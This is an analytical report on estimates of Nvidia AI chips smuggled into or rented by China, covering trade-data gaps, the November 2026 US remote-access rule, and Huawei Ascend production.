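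Epoch raises its upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July 2025, after the US blocked the H20. The Financial Times had found one dealer offering racks of B200s for $489,000 each, with sales of nearly $400 million, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. If each rack held eight chips, the dealer sold about 6,500 chips in roughly three months, or 26,000 a year, more than double Epoch's usual limit. For those months, Epoch assigns a 1% chance to a vendor selling at a rate of 40,000 chips a year or more.

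The total will be too high if dealers exaggerate or sell the same chips to one another, and too low if reporters missed many of them.

The resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### How Epoch blends the two results

Epoch takes a weighted average of the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite that weighting.

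This is because Epoch averages individual draws from the simulation instead of the two medians. Both sides occasionally produce very high totals, and one such draw raises the average even when the other side's draw is ordinary. For example, draws of 400,000 and 2 million, weighted equally, average 1.2 million.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because an extreme draw from one side is usually averaged with a moderate draw from the other. That is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. A more cautious method would pick one side's result at random for each draw, treating the two as alternative answers to the same question. With lognormal curves fitted to the published figures and a 60% weight on diversion, this method gives a median of about 590,000 H100e and an interval of 190,000 to 1.9 million. Part of the precision in Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million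 therefore comes from the averaging.

For 2024, Epoch divides its annual smuggling total among quarters in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise from about 18% of the year's smuggling in the first quarter to 33% in the fourth therefore comes from the assumption that smuggling followed supply.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch took its dealer calculation largely from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had given even odds that the number would exceed 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort. The estimate grew elevenfold as reporters found more dealers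 and larger orders.

Their model simulates two smuggling routes, which CNAS describes in a note to the paper's summary. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server or chip makers and re-export some of the chips. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, also set out the routes smugglers might take before estimating quantities.

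Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one site stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, which seems to be how they reached their figure of around 100,000. They call the data patchy and think some listings are fake or for counterfeit goods, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

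In one passage, they say the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips in 2024. Their model supports only the weaker wording they use elsewhere, "more likely than not", because its median estimate is 140,000 chips and the lower end of its range is 10,000.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates that a cumulative 452,000 H100e were smuggled into China. The total is the CNAS median for 2024 plus 312,000 H100e from a simulation of 2025. Zakaria raised the 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000, after the Supermicro case became public.

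| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

All figures are in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch converted the CNAS figure to this unit. The CNAS figure is lower than ChinaTalk's for the same year because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, while ChinaTalk counts every chip as one H100e. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

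ChinaTalk's interval is also wider than its inputs justify. ChinaTalk added the lower ends of the two annual intervals (17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500) and the upper ends (780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000). That is correct only if the two years' errors always go in the same direction. If an overestimate for 2024 could coincide with an underestimate for 2025, the true 90% interval is narrower.

Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's for two reasons, which contribute similar amounts. Epoch estimates that more chips were smuggled (280,000 against 216,000) and that a larger share were B200s or B300s, which raises the average computing power per chip. With ChinaTalk's mix of models, Epoch's computing-power estimate would fall from 480,000 to about 404,000.

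### Why their agreement is weak evidence

The three estimates are fairly close by the standards of this field, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024. The resale side of Epoch's estimate uses the CNAS ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and for ordinary sales per vendor. As expected, multiplying the midpoints of those ranges gives 144,000 chips, almost exactly the CNAS median. Epoch and ChinaTalk also both use the Supermicro case and the Financial Times investigation. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria gave Epoch feedback on its report.

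The three models rely on a small body of journalism. Allen told a House of Representatives committee in *Written Testimony* that reporters from The Information interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks in 2024, each with evidence of more than $100 million in sales. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one $120 million order, the eight networks would account for at least 16,000 chips. If the people interviewed exaggerated, all three models' estimates would probably be too high.

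The diversion side of Epoch's model is the most independent part because it draws on indictments, which rest on emails, invoices and bank records. But almost 40% of the computing power in the alleged diversions comes from Megaspeed, and there is no indictment in that case.

Estimates of China's total computing power can't establish how many chips were smuggled. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese AI models need and reached nearly the same national total as the first. This makes the total somewhat more credible but is weak evidence about smuggling. ChinaTalk's range for chips used remotely is 1.2 million H100e wide, more than twice its smuggling estimate, so an error in the remote-use estimate could easily offset an error in the smuggling estimate.

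Subtracting every known owner's chips from Nvidia's total sales doesn't work as a way to estimate smuggling either. In April 2026, Epoch corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). That error was larger than Epoch's median estimate of the total number of chips smuggled.

### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records

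Trade statistics are a useful check because they don't depend on dealers or prosecutors. Two countries' records of the same trade, called mirror trade data, should roughly match. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares China's and Malaysia's figures for servers in 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's April report.

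Smuggling would explain why the mismatch runs in this direction. Exporters in Malaysia have good reason to hide restricted chips from customs, especially since the country introduced permits in 2025. The servers that officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 were described as "electric components", according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Importers in China have much less reason to hide the chips, because selling them there is legal. Chinese customs could therefore correctly record a server that was misdeclared when it left Malaysia.

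The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 91,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of H100s at $35,000 each, or about 180,000 with the mix of models that Epoch assumes for the Supermicro servers. Those figures are about a seventh and just over a quarter of Epoch's estimate of 660,000, which is plausible for one route among several. Adding the gap to Epoch's estimate could count some chips twice, because some of the cases on Epoch's list also ran through Malaysia.

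There are several innocent explanations for a gap like this, and some are much better than others.

Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. This might add 10% to China's figure, but that figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Even if the price of every server also doubled on the way, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $1.3 billion, leaving $2.5 billion unexplained.

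Shipping delays make little difference over two years, although a server that leaves in December may arrive in January and be counted in a different year. For delays to explain the gap, more than $3 billion of servers would have had to leave Malaysia just before 2024 began, five times what Malaysia recorded over the next two years. When trade is growing, delays also normally make recorded imports smaller than recorded exports, but here the imports are larger.

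The international customs heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. China's $3.8 billion may therefore include ordinary machines if the comparison uses a broad code. It may also include servers with H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025. A broad code wouldn't explain why China's and Malaysia's figures differ unless the two countries put the same goods under different codes. Malaysia might honestly have recorded some servers as computer parts, and its exports of parts to China would show whether this happened. Weights would also help distinguish servers from laptops, because an H100 server costs over $2,000 per kilogram, several times as much as a typical laptop.

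**Re-exports** are probably the best innocent explanation for the mismatch in trade figures. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. If a factory in Malaysia ships a server to Hong Kong and a trader takes it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The figures then don't match, even though both countries reported honestly. But smuggled servers can take the same route. Grunewald and Fist quote a Financial Times finding that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or Nvidia processors to Hong Kong before bringing them across the border.

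The rule on origin also weakens the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan or the United States and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records under Taiwan or the United States. A server would appear under Malaysia only if somebody assembled it there, declared the wrong origin or left the origin unclear.

The server trade stands out because the two sets of records disagree. Growth alone would not be suspicious. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore also rose sharply in 2025, overtaking those from the United States, as supply chains moved to the region.

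Malaysia's import figures are of little help because they are so large. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The entire two-year gap is worth less than two months of imports at that rate, so it could go unnoticed among legitimate deliveries to Malaysian data centres. Records of individual shipments cover too little to be of much help either. The 50 shipments of restricted chips that C4ADS identified were worth $13.4 million, or about 0.4% of the gap.

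Valuation and timing are therefore not the main cause, but product codes and re-exports still could be. The trade data make multibillion-dollar smuggling through Malaysia more likely. They are the best evidence so far that doesn't come from press reports or prosecutors, but they don't yet show how much of the $3.2 billion was AI chips.

### Data that would narrow the range

A reliable count of Megaspeed's processors would probably improve the estimate most in the short term. In the simplified calculation with 25% detection, finding all 50,000 missing chips outside China would lower the total from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e, while proof that they all went to China would raise it to about 790,000. The Supermicro trial could have a similar but smaller effect, since the total would be about 226,000 H100e higher if all of the servers reached China than if half did.

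The detection rate is harder to estimate. The most direct method would be to trace a sample of smuggled servers on sale in China back to their original buyers. If 25 out of 100 came from companies already under suspicion, that would support Epoch's 25%. Reporters have photographed such servers, so collecting serial numbers may be possible, though dealers have good reason to remove them. US officials can't easily do this themselves because Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly limit American investigations in China, according to Grunewald and Fist.

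Random inspections outside China would also help, because inspectors mostly visit sites that already look suspicious. But inspectors would need to check more than labels. Allen cites a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming relabeled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. The US also has few inspectors. Grunewald and Fist report that a single American export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

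Grunewald and Fist propose two ways to collect the information routinely. One is a rule requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or sell a controlled chip, which would create the ownership register that analysts now lack. The other is software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Neither would give an exact count of smuggled chips, since smugglers could file false notices and a chip that fails to report may be broken or switched off. Even so, knowing what share of the chips sold to Southeast Asia had stopped reporting would be far better evidence of the scale of smuggling than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

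## Nvidia chips abroad that Chinese companies use

A Chinese company can train a model on H100s in a data centre outside China, in Malaysia or Virginia for example. It can rent the chips or own them through a foreign subsidiary. This offshore use probably gives Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does, and much of it appeared to be legal until November 2026.

### The routes and their legal status

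| Route | Owner of the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a US cloud company, inside the United States | US company | Not covered | Not covered |
| Renting from a US cloud company, abroad | US company | Generally treated as lawful | Licence needed above about 760 H100s |
| Renting from an Asian data-centre firm | Asian company | Generally treated as lawful | Licence needed above about 760 H100s |
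| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Chinese group | Lawful until November 2023, then licence needed | Licence needed |

The history of the subsidiary route is less clear than the table suggests. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes an opening of about a year, from May 2025, when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion rule, until 2026, when it said it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign operations. But Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* found no announced change to that requirement in May 2025. Both accounts could be right if the requirement formally remained in place while exporters doubted that anyone was enforcing it. It is unclear how many chips exporters shipped during that period, and the 2026 guidance let data centres keep using them.

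Renting looked safer because BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover it, but it still carried legal risk. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List.

Chinese companies were renting computing power from foreign clouds before the AI Diffusion rule was shelved in May 2025, although Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* traces the rental loophole to that decision. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds.

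The routes are also hard to tell apart. Some data-centre firms rent out only the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers. Megaspeed, for example, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, according to ChinaTalk. A contract between ByteDance and a Malaysian data centre therefore doesn't show whether ByteDance, Oracle or someone else owns the chips inside, and which licence requirement applies depends on who owns them.

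### Who uses the chips, and where

In one small case, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. The Malaysian government's finding of no illicit trade is believable, since renting the servers didn't obviously require anyone to break Malaysian or American law.

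The suitcases also bear on whether long-distance delays keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that they probably did. This is doubtful, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly with each other, inside one building, and need very little from Beijing once the training data has arrived. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out under the article. By November, ChinaTalk itself counted rented clusters as a third of the computing power that China could use for its most advanced models.

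ByteDance appears to be the largest Chinese user of Nvidia chips abroad. Much of the evidence comes from the Malaysian state of Johor, where the data-centre company DayOne runs the two largest sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. That is probably right, but a share of revenue can't be converted into a number of chips. ByteDance also uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, which was the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's April estimate.

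ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam with probably Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, equivalent to about 300,000 B200s. Three Johor sites, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge, hold roughly 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam. Because so few sites hold most of the computing power, one mistake about who rents a large building in Johor could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of H100e. The concentration should also make inspections easier.

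Two other cases are large, but neither shows chips in use:

- **Tencent and Oracle.** Oracle reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, then cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns.
- **ByteDance and Alibaba.** A disclosure by the House of Representatives on 19 November showed that the two companies had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without acting on it.

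At $27,000 each, the H200s in those applications would have cost about $30 billion. The applications are a good indication of how much more computing power the companies want abroad, but a count of the chips China has should not include these H200s.

The evidence for smaller developers is less complete. ChinaTalk's April model includes INF Tech, whose chip count is confirmed, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Nvidia through a company called Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of Blackwell use. If DePue is right, the developers had access to chips that they could not legally buy in China. His analysis can't distinguish rented Blackwells from smuggled ones, so it supports estimates of both but can't establish the number of either.

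### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The main estimates come from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Mint reports the institute's estimate of a 24% share for 2026, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives its figures in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Estimate | Rented computing power | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million H100e (0.6–1.8 million) | 37% |
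| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | About 1 million H100e | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100e | About 20% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million H100e | 32% |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell between April and November because its total for China roughly doubled while its figure for rented computing power rose slightly. ChinaTalk built a new model between the two estimates, so the fall doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

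The April figure may well have been too high. If Chinese companies rented 1.2 million H100e in November, and sites in Johor and Batam had added 700,000 of that since January, the companies would have started the year with only about 500,000, half the April median. The comparison isn't exact because the November figure covers only computing power suited to training the most advanced models, so it probably leaves out smaller rentals.

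ChinaTalk reached its April figure with another Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each known cluster a range, added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia based on tender documents and press reports, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. The four major American cloud providers could have narrowed the range considerably, but all declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese companies.

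Power capacity offers a rough check, and it gives a figure of about the right size. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted, before the new rule, that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, so they were presumably leasing just under 2 gigawatts at the time. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 2 gigawatts could run 1.4 million H100s. The actual computing power could be higher because newer chips do more work per watt, or lower because some of the leased space may be empty or hold ordinary servers.

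The institute expected renting to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling only 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The institute made that forecast before BIS changed the rules.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS issued its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision applies when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre that will give restricted companies access to more than about 760 H100s, or 333 B200s. If the 300 servers in the Wall Street Journal's account held H100s, they would have about three times the threshold number.

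The restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, including Malaysia or Germany. The summary of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly places the data centres in the embargoed countries.

The requirement extends to customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule still applies if a supplier builds American chips into a foreign-made server.

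A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries now need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the parties meet reporting requirements. Oracle can therefore send chips to its own site in Johor without this country licence, but it would still need a licence under the main provision to rent a large number of them to ByteDance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

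The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the American export control system.

### A licence requirement, and what happens to existing contracts

The rule requires a licence and does not ban American chips, according to Katten and the BIS text. BIS will review applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year. Press and political accounts differ on whether the rule is a ban. A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), says it will "block" Chinese AI companies' remote access.

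Under the rule, a Chinese company now has a better chance of approval if it rents H200s in Malaysia than if it buys them for its own data centre there, since purchases still face a presumption of denial. In practice, the difference depends on how many licences BIS grants, and the rule doesn't specify what BIS will consider. BIS left the applications from ByteDance and Alibaba undecided, so case-by-case review could also become an effective ban if BIS delays its decisions.

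Existing contracts don't lapse automatically, but a data centre that was already renting out significant computing power to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or by 17 February 2027. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". Mint also mentions fines, criminal charges and blacklisting. Those penalties may apply to new rentals, or to past ones if BIS pursues them under its reading of the 2023 rule, but the only penalty in the transition clause is restrictions on future exports. An operator with all the chips it needs might take the risk, although it would eventually want newer ones.

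Lawyers don't know exactly which arrangements the 90 days cover, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the information they must now collect from customers. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period.

### Weak points

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be very large, because ByteDance's main business is recommending videos. Chris McGuire said on a ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The text limits the exemption to computing power used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, but an H100 that ranks videos can also train a chatbot, and an inspector couldn't tell the difference by looking at the server.

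The gap for data centres inside the United States may be harder to close. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that BIS has few tools because a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the buyer belongs to a foreign group. Congress could give BIS more tools, and the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

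BIS had supported legislation like that bill, apparently because it thought it lacked the legal power to regulate remote access, as WilmerHale notes. A cloud company fighting a penalty in court would surely cite that support as evidence against the agency.

Enforcement is the largest unknown. A week after the rule came out, President Trump lobbied for Jensen Huang, a prominent critic of strict chip controls, to return to Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path between strict enforcement and trading the controls away the most likely outcome. The historian Chris Miller told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make the rule a pretty big shift. ChinaTalk's model roughly supports him, since it estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power the rule stops, China's computing power for advanced models would fall a little over a month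 further behind by the end of 2028.

Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures may help with counting the chips there.

### What Nvidia could lose

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China was about 2% of its revenue in the October 2026 quarter, which implies an annual revenue rate of around $480 billion. The forecast loss is roughly a tenth of that. It would buy 1.6 to 2.3 million H200s at $27,000 each, or considerably more computing power if spent on Blackwell chips.

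This forecast of sales that Nvidia may lose is a useful indication of how much business depends on offshore use, but it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies use. It leaves out the chips already running in Johor, which were paid for earlier. It could also include lost sales to Malaysian or Brazilian companies that have no Chinese customers but are stuck waiting for licences. And if American companies bought every chip that Chinese tenants had to give up, Chinese use would fall sharply without Nvidia losing any sales.

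### China's response

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule on 17 November and promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion the same day. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure.

A week later, on 24 November, Beijing made a conciliatory move by extending its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The extension runs only to 27 January, and a pause on further Chinese controls on rare earths expires on 10 January. Both dates fall before the February deadline for data centres, so Beijing could retaliate by letting either measure lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher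 at the commerce ministry, told reporters that China was "having some patience" but had many options, according to Hindustan Times.

The American rule could change too. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, and law firms' briefings from late November and early December still describe the rule in its original form.

### Does renting count as leakage?

Leakage means Chinese access to controlled chips that the rules were meant to prevent, and people disagree about which kinds of access those are. Lawler told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the rules. There are good reasons for this view. Since 2022 the stated aim has been to limit China's access to advanced computing, and a model trained in Johor works just as well as one trained in Shenzhen. A trained model is also easy to bring to China, since one with a trillion weights at one byte each takes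 up one terabyte and fits on a single hard drive.

The argument for not restricting rental is that the chips remain subject to laws outside China. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the American government may have left cloud access open on purpose, because it lets officials see what Chinese technology companies are doing, preserves American market share and gives Washington leverage for later. At least the leverage is real, since Oracle dropped its lease to Tencent after officials complained, and operators in Johor now have a deadline to get a licence. Washington has no comparable power over Nvidia chips inside China.

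The argument that renting out chips lets US officials see what Chinese customers do with them is less convincing. Before November 2026, data centres had no general duty to tell the US government who was renting their chips, and cloud companies wouldn't give outside researchers even a rough percentage for Chinese customers. If officials could see what those customers were doing, they have published very little of it. The new requirement to identify customers should strengthen the argument.

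Cutting off access would quickly hurt a company that runs a chatbot from Malaysia, but it wouldn't take away a model that has already been trained. Chips abroad may also be moved. Megaspeed's missing processors were supposed to be in South-East Asian data centres, and Mint warns that the crackdown could set off a rush to smuggle newly idle chips into China.

Offshore use should therefore count as leakage when the question is what Chinese companies can train, though it is less permanent than smuggling. Most rentals before November 2026 are much harder to call violations, whatever BIS now says about its 2023 rule. The leakage label will become harder to apply if BIS licenses ByteDance's rentals in February, because they will then be authorised but give ByteDance the same computing power as before.

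## How many Ascend chips Huawei has made and who bought them

Chinese companies that can't buy or rent enough Nvidia chips turn mainly to Huawei's Ascend line. The best estimates put Ascend output at about 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, but they are less certain than the figures for Nvidia. Analysts can estimate Nvidia's sales from its published revenue, but Huawei is not publicly listed and doesn't publish unit sales, so analysts have to estimate its output from what its suppliers could have made.

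### Dies and chips

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys, which also contains memory. Huawei's 910B has one compute die and its 910C has two, so a million dies is enough for a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis, for example, calculates that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which assumes two dies per 910C.

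Even specialists seem to confuse counts of dies with counts of finished chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips. SemiAnalysis's September report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), gave rather different numbers. It projected enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 1.5 million chips made from 2.5 million dies. It forecast 805,000 finished chips for 2025 and 250,000–300,000 for 2026. McGuire may have used another SemiAnalysis estimate, but he appears to have reported the 1.5 million chips as dies and the 2026 forecast as the one for 2025.

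### From wafers to good dies

A factory prints many dies on a silicon wafer, tests them and throws away the ones that don't work. The share that works is the yield. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one, and yield falls exponentially as die area grows.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of the phone chips made by SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, work, then only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The table applies that defect density to Huawei's AI chips.

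| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one compute die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The 70% is an assumption, and real yields may be better, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest. But the comparison explains why the 950 has a lower arithmetic rating than the 910C it replaces. McGuire thinks this may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more of them from each wafer. These are largely the same explanation, because Huawei would have had much less reason to shrink the die if SMIC's yields matched TSMC's.

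SMIC still seems to have had enough capacity. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. At seven chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would make almost 1.7 million 910Cs a year, before any losses in packaging. (They write that 20,000 wafers could produce "millions" of dies a month, but they presumably meant a year, since that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies.) But other customers compete for the same production lines, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable process is running at more than 93% of capacity.

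### A calculation from memory

Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled a lot of foreign HBM, and China made very little of its own. SemiAnalysis and Epoch both consider memory the main limit on Huawei's output, so counting the stacks gives a ceiling on the number of chips.

Epoch uses this method to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make from the stock it had left at the start of 2026:

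| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks of 16 GB in China | – | 13 million |
| Huawei's share | 80% of 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Stacks in 300,000 910Bs | 4 each | 1.2 million |
| Stacks in 610,000 910Cs | 8 each | 4.9 million |
| Stacks used, with packaging losses | 6.1 million ÷ 80% | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left | 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs from the remaining stacks | 2.8 million × 80% ÷ 8 | 280,000 |

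The middle rows show Huawei's estimated production in late 2024 and 2025. Epoch then adds 150,000 910Cs, because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved enough of its own memory stock to make that many more chips. This brings the total to 430,000.

The result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei could make only about 150,000 more 910Cs from the stock if it got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and 410,000 if it got 90%. Nobody outside the trade knows the actual share, so Epoch estimates it from Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce.

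The calculation also conflicts with the SemiAnalysis account of 2025. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could easily have made more than 805,000 chips that year with enough memory, and they expected the stock of foreign memory to run out by the end of the year. But by their figures for each model, those chips needed only about 5.8 million memory stacks, or 7.3 million including the packaging losses Epoch assumes. That should have left more than 5 million stacks in China. Other Chinese chip designers may have held many of them, Huawei may have lost more in packaging than Epoch assumes, or it may have been rationing its stock.

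### Dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea

Much of the hardware in the Ascend chips made so far came from abroad. Epoch cites a 910C teardown that found compute dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei got the dies through Sophgo, a company that Epoch describes as a shell and that bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC. Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million and call the arrangement a violation of export controls. Those two figures imply a price of only about $170 per die.

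The dies TSMC made could have supplied Huawei's entire production for two years. SemiAnalysis estimates imply that Huawei made about 600,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs in 2024 and 2025, which contain 2 million dies. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million, still fewer than TSMC had made. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC supplied some of the dies Huawei used, while McGuire suspects that TSMC made the vast majority or even all of them.

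Most of the memory arrived legally. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks. It sent 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of US controls on HBM on the 2nd and the compliance deadline at the end of the month. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signalling the controls months in advance.

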